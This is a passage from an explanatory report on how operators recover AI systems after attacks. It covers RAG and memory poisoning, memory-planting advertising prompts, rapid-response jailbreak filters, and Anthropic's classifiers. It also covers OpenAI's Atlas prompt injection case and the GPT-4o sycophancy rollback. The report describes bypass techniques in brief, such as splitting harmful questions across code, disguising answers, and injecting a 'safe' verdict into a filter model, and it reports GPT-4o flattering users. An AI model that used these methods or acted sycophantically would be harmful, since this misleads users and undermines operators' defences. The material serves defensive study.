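Zhang, Liu and colleagues also tried two adaptive attacks, in which poisoned texts contained the correct answer or claimed to support it. RAGForensics still missed no more than 4.7 per cent of these texts. But later the same year, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) reported in *Who Taught the Lie?* that RAGForensics fails when an attacker disguises the link between the text and the wrong answer. The first adaptive tests had been too easy, as they were for the defences against altered images.

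Their own tool, RAGOrigin, ranks passages by how close they are to the question, divides them into groups of K and generates an answer from each group. It stops once enough groups give an answer different from the wrong one under investigation. It then scores each passage covered so far by how close its vector is to the question's, how well its meaning matches the question, and how strongly it pushes the model towards the wrong answer. A clustering method separates high scores from low ones, so nobody has to guess how many texts the attacker planted. The researchers tested the tool against 15 attacks on seven collections, the largest containing 16.7 million texts, and report high accuracy with only slightly more computation.

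*Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) introduces TRACE, a tool that detects poisoned texts without being given the wrong answer in advance. In its developers' own comparison, it detected them better than RAGForensics and took less time per question on average. If these results hold up in real use, an operator could search for poison before anyone complained, which could save more time than faster tracing would.

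RAGCharacter, the tool presented in *Needle-in-RAG* (2026), traces a wrong answer to the exact characters that caused it. An operator could then delete one false sentence and keep the rest of the document. The tool relies on a log of what the AI system retrieved when it gave the answer, which is one of the records CoSAI tells operators to keep.

### Rolling back to a nightly copy

An operator who can't trace every false item can restore the whole store from a copy made before the attack. In an invented example, a housing association's assistant answers tenants from a store that grows at a steady rate of 500 documents a day. The association copies the store daily at 02:00. An attacker using a contractor's stolen password adds three false repair notices a day, while the contractor adds one genuine document a day. Staff discover the attack at 14:00 on a Thursday, and one person can check 60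 documents an hour.

| | Attack began 1 day ago | Attack began 30 days ago |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the last clean copy | 1.5 days | 30.5 days |
| Documents added since that copy | 750 | 15,250 |
| False notices among them | 3 | 90 |
| Genuine documents lost in a rollback | 747 | 15,160 |
| Time to check everything added since the copy | 12.5 hours | 254 hours |
| Documents from the contractor's account since the attack began | 4 | 120 |
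| Time to check only those | 4 minutes | 2 hours |

Restoring the copy may take only minutes in both cases. But after the longer attack, the assistant would lack a month of genuine documents, and one person would need almost 32 eight-hour days to check them and add them back. The assistant might correctly answer questions about older documents again on Thursday, but it might take several more weeks to do the same for questions about the missing month.

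Provenance records make most of this work unnecessary. If the store logs which account added each document, staff can quarantine the contractor's 120 documents, check them in two hours and put the 30 genuine ones back. The rest of the store stays in use throughout.

If staff wrongly dated the longer attack to Monday and restored that morning's copy, about 80 false notices would remain. If the association kept copies for only 14 days, none would be clean. A rollback would also bring back anything staff had deliberately deleted since the copy was made, including personal data that a tenant had asked them to remove.

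Staff can selectively delete poisoned documents and memories without knowing when the attack began, but only if they have complete records of where each entry came from and can identify the sources the attacker used. Selective deletion is much harder if the attacker edited a genuine document or used many accounts.

### Memories built on other memories

Deleting a false memory may leave behind other memories that the assistant derived from it. The survey of memory security calls incomplete removal the central risk at this stage. It also describes MemCut, a test that distinguishes information that ordinary retrieval still finds from information that a model can recover only if someone gives it the surviving records. Repeating the questions that the assistant got wrong checks only for the first kind.

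Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, tried to remove both a false memory and its consequences. In one of their examples, a poisoned preference affects a claim, a plan, an answer and a new memory. Their software records which memories supported each claim, action and later memory. After someone identifies a faulty memory, the software follows these links forward. It keeps items that have independent support, deletes or quarantines memories that don't, and repeats only the steps needed for a new answer.

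In 150 test cases involving shopping, travel and customer support, the new method gave a correct new answer ("correct service resumed") 85.3 per cent of the time, compared with 77.3 per cent for the best alternative, in which a language model judges what to repair. The new method also used 41.8 per cent fewer model calls. But it was worse at preventing the failure from happening again ("recurrence blocked"). When the agent reused the repaired memory, the failure recurred at a rate of 26.6 per cent, compared with 12.1 per cent for the alternative.

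Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to repeating fewer steps. The rule for derived memories may also contribute. It quarantines an unsupported memory only if that memory contains a specific detail from the false one, such as a number or date, so a looser paraphrase could stay in use. On 50 further cases, the method answered correctly 68.0 per cent of the time, against 54.0 per cent for the next best method, and had a recurrence rate of 5.9 per cent. The method can't undo effects outside the agent, such as an order already placed.

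Provenance also performed best in PurgeBench, a test in which Munirathinam planted 30 false entries in a memory and compared seven ways of cleaning it. The score is

RC = H(ER, UR) × RR

where ER is the share of poison removed, UR measures how much legitimate memory survives, RR measures how well the poison stays away, and H is the harmonic mean, which is zero if either value is zero. Doing nothing and wiping the whole memory therefore both score zero. Deleting everything from untrusted sources scored 0.64. A method with an ER of 0.8, a UR of 0.9 and an RR of 0.75 would get about the same result.

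Software that looks for suspicious content scored only 0.036, because the planted entries were plausible false statements without the usual signs of an attack. No automatic method except wiping the memory removed instructions embedded in otherwise genuine memories from trusted sources. Munirathinam's tool quarantines such memories for a person to review. He designed both the test and the memory format that did best in it, so the ranking needs independent confirmation.

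*Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) proposes weakly probing an agent's memories to expose poisoned ones, then making the agent forget only those. This avoids auditing the memory continuously. In a test with several cooperating agents, some of which received malicious information, the system completed 92.96 per cent of its tasks. This encouraging result doesn't show how much poison remained, since an agent can complete a task without using a false memory.

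### Recommendations planted in assistants' memories

Microsoft (2026) reported in February that companies were trying to plant advertising in the memories of AI assistants. Its researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic for 60 days and found links carrying 50 different prompts that attempted this. The prompts came from 31 companies, all legitimate businesses, in fields including finance and health. Ready-made tools for adding such links to a website were freely available.

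Many of the links were behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking one opened the assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contained a request to summarize the page and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant followed that instruction, its answers could favour the company weeks later in an unrelated conversation. The number of affected users is unknown because Microsoft counted attempts, and their success varied between assistants and over time.

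Users can remove a planted memory themselves. Most assistants list saved memories on a settings page, where users can delete one entry or all of them. Microsoft 365 Copilot also lets users turn memory off. Deleting an entry takes seconds once the user has found it, but few people check the list. Those who do may mistake an entry naming a "trusted source" for something they once asked for. Microsoft also suggests asking the assistant to justify a suspicious recommendation. The answer may be informative, but it may be no more reliable than Grok's account of its own posts.

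Security teams can search emails, Teams messages and click records for assistant links containing words such as "remember" or "trusted source". Microsoft's sample searches cover a week and can extend to 30 days, so they could miss a link clicked 40 days ago whose saved memory could still influence answers. A matching link doesn't prove that the assistant saved anything, so someone still has to check the memories saved for that user.

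Vendors can block known malicious prompts, separate outside content from the user's instructions and show users what the assistant has saved. Microsoft does all three, and says that some behaviours reported earlier no longer work. But blocking new prompts doesn't delete the memories that earlier ones planted. A vendor that recorded the link that each memory came from could delete all the entries from one campaign at once. If it recorded only that the text came from the user's input box, it couldn't tell planted memories from genuine requests.

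### Why the model usually needs no repair

As Zhang and colleagues note in their work on RAGOrigin, poisoned texts do not directly alter the parameters of the retriever or the language model, so the operator usually needs to clean only the store. CoSAI's memory procedure mentions retraining as an alternative to a reset if the attack affected an agent's planning, but a reset should be enough if the weights haven't changed.

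Deleting a poisoned memory may not be enough if the provider later trains on stored conversations. Suppose the provider exports conversations on the first of each month, and an assistant repeats a planted claim from the 20th until staff delete the memory on the 5th. The export already contains up to 12 days of affected conversations, and deleting the memory doesn't remove them. If training hasn't started, staff can easily remove those conversations from the export. If it has finished, the new model may repeat the claim even with an empty memory, and the operator then has to deal with contaminated training data.

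## Filters built from a few examples of an attack

Cleaning a store removes the attacker's text but doesn't stop the attacker from sending more. To block a repeat without changing the model, an operator can put a filter in front of it, but may have only one or two examples of the attack to build the filter from. Laboratory tests suggest that one example can be enough to block most attacks of the same type. They provide much less evidence of how long an operator needs to find that example and put the filter into service.

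In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested such filters on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to give harmful answers it has been trained to refuse. The attacker in a jailbreak is the user, whereas the attacks on Copilot came from a stranger's email, but a filter can check the text in both cases. By November 2024, people had publicly broken several new defences within hours of their release. Peng and colleagues therefore proposed that developers watch for new jailbreaks and respond quickly, instead of trying to build a defence that never fails.

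### From one example to a thousand

The researchers used three language models: GPT-4o, Llama-3-Instruct-8B and Mistral-7B-Instruct. They filtered the prompts to each one with Llama Guard 2, another language model, which either blocks a prompt or lets it through. They then tried six types of attack, using one version of each that the filter's developers had observed and one variant that they had not.

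| Attack | Observed version | Unseen variant |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | A second language model rewrites the prompt until it works | Adds translated words, misspellings and random characters |
| ReNeLLM | Hides the request in a table or program to complete | Hides it in a paragraph to complete |
| Skeleton Key | Tells the model to answer everything but add a warning | Also tells it to begin by agreeing |
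| Many-shot | Fills the prompt with examples of a model giving harmful answers | Uses more examples |
| Crescendo | Leads up to the request over several messages | Encodes the messages |
| Cipher | Encodes the request with shifted letters or number codes | Uses Morse code |

The strongest method works as follows.

1. The operator records a successful attack.
2. A language model summarises the attack's strategy and writes new prompts that use it for other harmful purposes. The researchers generated 1,000 for each type of attack.
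3. The operator trains the filter on the real and generated attacks, mixed with an equal number of harmless prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT.
4. The operator adjusts the score at which the filter blocks a prompt, so that it refuses about as many harmless prompts as before.

Training changes the filter's weights but not those of the model behind it. The researchers tested the new filter on harmful requests that were not in its training data.

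Some of the generated attacks were poor, but the filter still learned enough from the rest. One was meant to be a request for help breaking into a network but was a vague question about secure access. Another was meant to be a request for a bomb but was a request for a device that could send a warning signal in an emergency.

### How well the five methods worked

After one example of each type of attack, the trained filter reduced the success rate by an average of 99.6 per cent for the observed versions and 93.6 per cent for the variants. If 500 of 1,000 attempts had succeeded before, about two attempts using an observed version would still succeed, and about 32 using a variant.

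Peng and colleagues also tested four other methods. In one, a language model wrote text patterns to match the attacks. With one example of each type, these patterns cut the success of the observed versions more than 15-fold, but they did much worse against variants, probably because they depend on exact wording. A simple classifier that used the prompts' vectors also lost much of its effect on variants. Showing Llama Guard the five most similar known attacks before each decision remained more effective against variants.

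The last method added a reminder of the model's principles to the user's prompt. Without any generated attacks, it worked better than either the trained filter or the text patterns. But it hardly improved when the researchers supplied more generated attacks, and it ended up letting more attacks through than the trained filter. The trained filter improved the most. Its average failure rate, over observed versions and variants together, fell from 12 per cent with no generated attacks to about 1.3 per cent with 1,000 per type. Using a more capable model to write the attacks helped less consistently than generating more of them.

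All five methods increased refusals of harmless prompts, by a margin that Peng and colleagues consider acceptable. The trained filter increased them least. However, the harmless prompts used for training and testing all came from WildChat, and the researchers acknowledge that the filter may partly have learned what a typical WildChat prompt looks like. A bank or hospital whose customers write differently could see more false positives.

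### Why a small error rate blocks thousands of people

False positives add up quickly because nearly all inputs are harmless. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 inputs a day, 100 of which are attacks. A filter that catches 95 per cent of the attacks and wrongly blocks 0.5 per cent of everything else would stop 95 attacks and about 5,000 harmless inputs a day.

| | Attacks | Legitimate inputs |
|---|---|---|
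| Received | 100 | 999,900 |
| Blocked | 95 | About 5,000 |
| Let through | 5 | About 994,900 |

Fewer than 2 per cent of the blocked inputs are attacks. Checking each blocked input for one minute would take staff 85 hours a day. Raising the catch rate from 95 to 99 per cent would stop only four more attacks, while lowering the false positive rate to 0.05 per cent would let through about 4,500 more legitimate inputs.

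During a large campaign, attacks make up a larger share of the blocked inputs. If 20,000 of the 1,000,000 inputs are attacks, the same filter stops 19,000 of them and wrongly blocks 4,900 legitimate inputs, so about four in five blocked inputs are attacks.

Echauz, Kenemer and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Detector Health Management under Adversarial Campaigns*, reach a similar conclusion mathematically. In their simplified example, a classifier is right 93 per cent of the time in ordinary traffic. Letting an attack detector reverse the classifier's decisions lowers accuracy to 79 per cent, because the classifier had judged most of the suspicious inputs correctly. During a campaign, such reversals can restore much of the lost performance, although not for every mix of inputs. This is an argument for switching on a strict filter during an attack and relaxing it afterwards. An operator who forgets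 to relax it will keep losing accuracy on ordinary traffic, as the parcel depot would with its crude filter.

### Anthropic's classifiers from 2025 to 2026

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has deployed filters of this general kind. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two, one that checks the user's prompt and one that checks the model's answer as it appears. The developers write rules about what is allowed, called a constitution, and use them to generate harmful and harmless training examples. When a new threat appears, they can change the rules and generate more examples.

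Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that this first version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 to 4.4 per cent but increased computing costs by 23.7 per cent. In a public contest, people found one universal jailbreak, a strategy that works on most harmful questions in a field.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two general ways past the filters that further testing revealed. An attacker could scatter pieces of a harmful question through a computer program and have the model put them together. Or the attacker could have the model disguise its answer, for example by calling dangerous chemicals "food flavorings", so that the answer looked harmless to a filter that had not seen the question. Such tricks often make the model less capable. On a test of difficult science questions, one attack reduced Claude Opus 4's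 accuracy from 74 to 32 per cent, but another left it at 49 per cent, so attackers may find others that reduce accuracy less.

The 2026 system reads the question and answer together, in two stages. The first is a linear probe, which multiplies numbers that the model has already computed while writing by learned weights and adds them up to get a score. This costs almost nothing. The probe sends about 5.5 per cent of exchanges to the second stage, a separate language model trained as a classifier. The system then combines the two scores:

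final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

An exchange that the probe flags gets a second check instead of an immediate refusal, so the system can tolerate many false alarms from the probe. The two stages also tend to make different mistakes, so they work better together than either does alone. But the probe depends on the internal numbers of one model, so the developers would presumably have to retrain it whenever they replaced that model.

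| | First generation | 2026 system |
|---|---|---|
| Extra computing cost | 23.7% | About 1% |
| Refused queries in real traffic | 0.38% as first reported; 0.073% in the later comparison | 0.05% |
| Serious weaknesses found in testing | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 1 in 198,000 attempts |

The reduction in computation is large and fairly clear. The size of the fall in refusals depends on which rate is used for the older system. Anthropic reports a fall of 87 per cent, starting from 0.38 per cent. When Cunningham and colleagues compared the systems, they put the older one's rate at 0.073 per cent, which gives a fall of about a third. Some of the refused queries may have been real attacks.

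The evidence on robustness is encouraging but limited. A weakness counted as serious if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions. If the new system had been no better than the old one, testers would have expected to find about 3.7 such weaknesses in 198,000 attempts. Assuming independent attempts, they would have had about a 12 per cent chance of finding one or none. No tester found a universal jailbreak in the new system during more than 1,700 hours of work. Experts outside the contest found some in an intermediate version, using considerable effort and automated tools.

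In the example of 1,000,000 inputs, a false positive rate of 0.05 per cent would mean about 500 wrongly blocked inputs, still five times the number of attacks. The classifiers probably achieve such a low rate partly because they cover only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which few people ask about.

These filters also protect only the routes they run on. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filters against biological weapons were off for 11 months on one route. An operator repairing a filter should therefore check every route to the model, not only the one the attacker used.

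### A new filter for Claude Fable 5

Filters against hacking requests are harder to tune because defenders and attackers ask many of the same questions. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with deliberately strict filters, which even a question on another subject could set off. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that asking "What is protein?" got its author switched to a weaker model, although the same question soon got a normal answer.

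Researchers at Amazon then found a way to get Fable 5 to identify weaknesses in software and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. No attack using this method is known. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the method gave access only to routine defensive work, which many weaker models could also do. The company still trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the method in more than 99 per cent of cases. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Fable 5 sends blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so a harmless request flagged by mistake usually gets a weaker answer rather than none.

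Fable 5 was unavailable from 12 June until 1 July. Anthropic suspended it because the US government had imposed export controls that took effect immediately, and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality. The new classifier was ready by 30 June, 18 days after the order, but that time also included reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the 18 days went on training, so the length of the outage doesn't show how long the classifier took to build.

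### Attackers who change their methods

An attacker who knows about a filter will look for a way around it. *The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 evaluation, found that stronger adaptive attacks bypass defences against both jailbreaks and prompt injection. The unseen variants that Peng and colleagues used are a weaker test, because nobody designed them to defeat the new filter. The researchers warn that attackers might exploit particular features of a rapid-response system.

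In the researchers' experiment, the original Llama Guard stopped every many-shot attack until they added a note to each message saying that it was safe and that its safety assessment should be "safe". The filter is a language model too, so prompt injection can work on it. It can also read only a limited amount of text, so the researchers cut the middle out of longer prompts before passing them to it. An attacker who knew this could try to put the harmful part in the middle.

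The usual reply is that a deployed service can do more than judge inputs one at a time. In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) examined systems with millions of users and found that attackers seldom succeeded at the first attempt, even with full knowledge of the software and model. They recommend that a service stop answering after several suspicious inputs. They also found that operators could respond faster by updating the defences around the model than by changing the model itself, because other software often depends on the model's outputs staying the same.

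Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, measured how easy it is to detect repeated attempts. They attacked an image classifier that had already undergone adversarial training. An attacker who could see only its outputs needed about 72 queries on average to fool it with an altered image. Each image differed only slightly from the last, so they added a detector that compared new images with the previous 50. The detector caught 87 of 100 attacks, after about 22 queries on average. The operator could then slow down the account, block it or make the detector more sensitive.

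Attackers can adapt to this too. In a harder test, the attacker had full access to the model, and the detector at first caught 93 of 100 attacks. When the attacker sent 35 rounds of harmless images between attack rounds, the detector caught only 75, and with longer gaps nearly every attack succeeded. The extra queries take time and may cost money, and an attacker who guesses the wrong gap may still be caught. But an attacker could also spread the attempts over many accounts. To detect that, the service has to compare each query with those of all its users, which makes accidental matches more likely.

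These results may not carry over fully to language models. Two jailbreak prompts can use the same strategy with quite different wording, while the altered images were nearly identical. Watching for repeated attempts doesn't help if the attacker practises elsewhere, and neither does the logging of failed calls that David C recommends.

If attackers keep finding new methods, the operator's speed in blocking them matters as much as the quality of any single filter. Suppose an attacker needs 30 hours to find a new method, the time it took to find the one serious weakness in Anthropic's 2026 system. If the operator takes ten hours to notice and block each method, and the attacker then starts again, the system is vulnerable for ten of every 40 hours, or 25 per cent of the time. If the operator takes 90 hours, it is vulnerable for 75 per cent of the time. Blocking accounts helps by lengthening the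 attacker's search.

### The time before and after training

Peng and colleagues don't report how long any step of their method takes. Training uses at most about 12,000 prompts, each once, in batches of 32, or about 375 updates to the filter. On suitable hardware this should take hours at most, and possibly much less. The first examples of an attack may be enough to build a crude block within the hour that Microsoft's plan allows for containment. But the experiment starts when the operator already has a successful attack, and ends when the new filter has been tested on stored prompts.

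Finding the attack could easily take longer than all the training. Peng and colleagues assume that somebody can recognise a harmful answer after the user has received it. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes one way of doing this at Anthropic. After each reply, Claude follows an added instruction to assess the safety of the conversation and give it a priority for human review. On Fable 5, this method flags 78 per cent of the conversations that a more powerful classifier labels potentially harmful, and 94 per cent of the high-priority ones, with a false positive rate of 1 per cent. These figures measure agreement with another classifier, which may also miss attacks.

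At that rate, a service with 1,000,000 harmless conversations a day would get 10,000 false alarms, so the priority scores matter a great deal. According to Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*, the system doesn't block anything itself. Its false alarms therefore take up reviewers' time but don't interrupt users. The system has been running since June 2026, and Zhang and colleagues say it has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed. They don't say how long the misuse had been going on before the system revealed it.

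A reviewer then has to approve the new filter, which means deciding whether the example is really an attack, whether the generated variants resemble it, and how many false positives are acceptable. Peng and colleagues recognise that a fast response requires clear procedures and efficient testing and deployment, but their experiment doesn't include any of these.

A careful operator also releases the filter in stages, starting with a small share of traffic or having it score inputs without blocking them. Cunningham and colleagues ran their 2026 system this way on real traffic for a month. They were testing a whole new system, and an emergency filter would presumably get a shorter trial.

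Staged release reveals false positives much sooner than missed attacks. In the example service, a trial on 1 per cent of traffic covers about 10,000 inputs a day. A filter that wrongly blocks 0.5 per cent of them makes about 50 mistakes on the first day, enough for staff to notice. But the trial includes only about one attack a day. Even if the filter caught every one, staff would need 59 days to be 95 per cent confident that it catches at least 95 per cent of attacks. In practice, they have to use stored and generated attacks to check for misses, so the quality of the variants matters.

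How much of this an operator can skip depends on how much harm one successful attack can do. Peng and colleagues think rapid response works best when an attacker needs many exchanges to cause serious damage, because the operator then has time to step in. If a single answer could do great harm, a filter built afterwards would come too late to prevent it. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are already using to cripple a power grid, Anthropic proposes to start deploying preliminary measures as soon as it confirms the severity. It is also setting up a team to watch the main jailbreak-reporting channels around the clock.

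## Retraining, replacing or rolling back the model

A filter leaves the weakness in the model, and the operator can remove it only by changing the model. Restoring a sound earlier version, if one exists, may take about a day. Training a new version takes longer, and a model built into products already sold may never change.

Some attacks also contain very little that a filter could recognise. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an email that outside researchers used against ChatGPT in 2025. The email follows up on a meeting about a restructuring, lists some tasks, and mentions that the reader's assistant has full authorisation to look up an employee's details and submit them to a compliance system. In tests, the attack worked half the time when the user made one particular request. According to OpenAI, filters between an agent and the outside world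 don't usually catch fully developed attacks of this kind, because the filter would have to detect a lie, often without the necessary context.

A stricter filter would start blocking genuine office email, which also lists tasks and mentions authorisation. The best argument for training the agent itself to resist is that its input includes the user's request, so it can learn in training to reject instructions that don't serve that request. A filter could read the request too, but it would then have to make the same judgement as the agent.

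### The retrained browsing agent in ChatGPT Atlas

ChatGPT Atlas was a web browser with an agent mode, in which ChatGPT could view pages, click and type for the user. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (22 December 2025) describes how the company found a new class of prompt injection and retrained the agent to resist it.

1. OpenAI trained a language model to write prompt injections against the agent. It used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward, in this case a successful attack.
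2. The attacking model sent each draft to a simulator, which ran the agent against it and returned a record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacking model then revised the draft and tried again, several times over.
3. OpenAI trained new versions of the agent against the best attacks, giving priority to those that the agent failed to resist.
4. Engineers used the same records to improve safeguards around the model, such as monitoring and the safety instructions in its input.
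5. OpenAI released the new version to all Atlas users.

In the published example, the attacking model put an email in a user's inbox with instructions to write to the chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the chief executive the user's resignation instead. Other attacks led the agent through tens or hundreds of steps. The attacking model had an advantage over real attackers because it could see the agent's full reasoning, which OpenAI doesn't show outsiders.

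OpenAI wanted to find weaknesses before anyone exploited them, and no real attack prompted the update. It says it can also feed techniques seen in real attacks into the same process.

The company says only that it released the update "recently", and gives no times for the search, training, tests or release. Atlas launched in October 2025, so the update came less than 12 weeks later, but the search for attacks had begun long before that. The case shows that a vendor can retrain an agent in service and replace it for everyone, but it doesn't show how long this takes.

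OpenAI doesn't give the attacks' success rates before and after the retraining, so it is also hard to tell how well it worked. Like David C, the company doubts that anyone will ever fully solve prompt injection. At best, the new version stopped the attacks it had trained on, and others like them, from recurring.

OpenAI offered some support for retraining in March 2026, when it wrote that most of the attacks it knew of against ChatGPT fail because safety training makes the agent refuse. It gave no figures, and it still restricts what the retrained agent can do. For the remaining attacks, it relies on a mechanism called Safe Url, which detects when the agent is about to send information from a conversation to a third party, then either asks the user to confirm or blocks the transfer. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* describes an additional, optional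 setting for users at higher risk.

Atlas stopped working on 9 August 2026. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT for Chrome So It Can Read Your Tabs* describes this as a shift in browser strategy, so the closure isn't evidence that the retraining failed. OpenAI later gave its extension for Google's Chrome browser the same ability to operate web pages, including sites where the user is signed in, so the risk of hidden instructions now applies to the extension.

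### How long a rollback took for GPT-4o

The best-documented times for changing a large language model in service come from a training error rather than an attack. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the sequence of events.

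| April 2025 | Event | Approximate time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 24 to Friday 25 | OpenAI releases the update | One to two days |
| Saturday 26 to Sunday 27 | Staff monitor the model and recognise the problem | Two days |
| Late on Sunday 27 | Staff change the system prompt | Hours at most |
| From Monday 28 | OpenAI returns to the previous version | 24 hours |

OpenAI quickly changed the system prompt, which it said removed "much of the negative impact", while it prepared a slower rollback that removed the faulty version altogether.

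The rollback took a whole day even though the earlier version existed and needed no training. OpenAI attributes this to the need to keep the service stable and avoid new problems. ChatGPT's scale probably mattered too, since OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports 500 million users a week. A smaller operator might finish much sooner. But an operator that has to train a new model will usually need time to release it, on top of the time for training and testing.

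The rollback also discarded any improvements from the update, which was meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. An operator who rolled back after an input-data attack would likewise lose any improvements in the newer version, and might gain nothing because the older version may have the same weakness.

The faulty version had done well in automatic tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. Similarly, a model retrained in a hurry after an attack might resist that attack but have another fault that nobody thought to test for. The operator would then need a second rollback.

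### Neo, a new version with a filter for the old one

Attacks made for the old model may also work on a newly trained one. *Post-breach Recovery* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2022) studies this problem for image classifiers whose weights an attacker has copied from a server. The theft leaves the model unchanged but lets the attacker compute which small changes to an image will produce a chosen wrong answer.

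Retiring the stolen model and training another on the same data is not enough. In the experiments, altered images made from the stolen versions fooled those versions 97.2 per cent of the time on average. They still fooled the next version 86.6 per cent of the time if it had no filter. Models trained for the same task learn similar boundaries between classes, so they tend to share weaknesses. Collecting different training data might reduce the overlap but can be impractical. One of the study's datasets, 10,015 images of skin lesions, took 20 years to assemble.

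The researchers' system, Neo, therefore makes the new version deliberately different. It adds unrelated images to the training data for each class, for example pictures of one kind of traffic sign among the aeroplanes and another among the cats. A second model generates these extra images, and each version gets a different set. The versions behave almost identically on ordinary images, and their accuracy is less than one percentage point below a standard model's. They differ more on the altered images that an attacker would use.

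The filter looks for that difference. It takes the new version's answer y for an image x, and computes

Δ(x) = loss of the new version − loss of the stolen version

where the loss is −ln p, and p is the probability that a version assigns to y. Suppose the attacker has altered an image until the stolen version is 99 per cent sure that it shows a cat. Its loss is 0.01. The new version also answers "cat", but with a probability of only 30 per cent, so its loss is 1.20 and Δ is 1.19. For an ordinary picture of a cat, the probabilities might be 95 and 90 per cent, which gives a Δ of about 0.05. The filter blocks images with a Δ above a threshold, which the operator sets using legitimate images and the false positive rate it is willing to accept. If several versions have leaked, the filter uses the largest difference.

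Neo needs both the filter and a new version of the model. Most of the old attacks still work on the new version, so the filter has to catch them. It does this by comparing the new version with the stolen one, and if the stolen model were still in use, the difference would always be zero.

With a false positive rate of 5 per cent, the filter caught at least 99.3 per cent of attacks after one leak. If it does equally well on the attacks that fool the new version, their success rate falls from 86.6 per cent to about 0.6 per cent. At a false positive rate of 1 per cent, it still caught at least 98.9 per cent. Even wrongly flagging 1 per cent of legitimate inputs would be a heavy burden for a busy service, given how few of its inputs are attacks.

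An attacker who steals several versions of the model can design images that fool all of them but are less closely fitted to any one. In one set of tests, Δ for these images fell from 1.62 after one leak to 0.60 after seven, and the filter's success rate fell to 81 per cent. Shan and colleagues count the model as recovered if at most 20 per cent of attacks succeed. By that standard, Neo withstood an average of about seven to 11 leaks, depending on the task and the attack, while four alternative methods withstood fewer than two. With no false positives, Neo could still withstand about four.

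Attackers who made weaker alterations to avoid fitting the stolen version too closely gained little, since their images often failed to fool the new version. But the filter slows the system down, because every image has to go through each leaked version as well as the new one. After seven leaks, one answer took 91 milliseconds instead of 13 on the largest task.

Shan and colleagues measure recovery by the number of leaks rather than in hours. They trained 100 versions of each model for their tests, but an operator could keep just a few spare versions on a separate, secure machine. Restoring the system after a leak would then take only as long as swapping in a spare and setting the threshold. The method works only while the new version stays secret.

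### Altered speed-limit signs and cameras already sold

A company that has sold a model inside a camera may be unable to replace it as it could on its own servers.

In tests published in February 2020, researchers at the security firm McAfee altered a 35 mph speed-limit sign so that two 2016 Teslas with Mobileye cameras read it as 85. The researchers first developed stickers that fooled their own image classifier, then found that the same stickers worked on the closed Mobileye system. They removed stickers one by one until only a strip of black tape about two inches long was left, extending the middle bar of the 3.

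In one car, double-tapping a lever set the cruise control to the detected speed limit, and the car then began to accelerate towards 85 mph. The tester braked well before it reached that speed. This was a demonstration, and McAfee called the work "highly academic" at the time.

Anyone who notices the tape can remove it in seconds, and the next car's camera will then read the sign correctly. A car that has already passed may keep the wrong speed setting until its driver changes it. Neither fix repairs the camera, which tape on another sign could fool again.

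McAfee told Tesla about the weakness on 27 September 2019 and Mobileye on 3 October. When McAfee published its findings, neither company had expressed plans to fix the existing cameras. Mobileye said that more recent versions of the camera dealt with the problem. In very limited testing, the researchers found that a 2020 car with the latest version did not misread the sign. Tesla's newest cars no longer used Mobileye cameras and did not seem to read speed-limit signs.

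Buyers of new cars got the repair, but the older cameras stayed in what McAfee described as a sizeable share of Teslas on the road. Owners of those cars may remain vulnerable to the same attack until they sell or scrap them, which could take ten years or more. Until then, they can avoid the danger by setting the cruise control themselves.

*Electrical Tape on Sign Tricked a Tesla Into Speeding in a Test* (Claims Journal, 2020) quotes a company statement that autonomous vehicles will supplement sensing with other data, such as maps built from many drivers' observations. If the map gave a speed limit of 35 for the street, the car could reject a reading of 85 without any change to the camera's model. This could work well on mapped roads, but temporary limits would be harder to check.

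### Bad data that has entered the weights

Operators have to retrain, replace or roll back a model if bad input has changed its weights. Nobody outside Microsoft knows whether this happened to Tay, but the GPT-4o update shows how ordinary use can affect a model's training. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra training signal. It believes that such ratings can favour agreeable answers, and that the changes in the update together weakened the main signal that had held sycophancy in check. There is no suggestion that anyone manipulated the ratings, but an attacker with enough accounts could try to influence training this way.

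Deleting the ratings afterwards would not have changed the model, because training had already used them to adjust its weights. OpenAI could recover in a day because it still had a version from before the update. If every saved version was trained on the bad data, the operator has to retrain without it.

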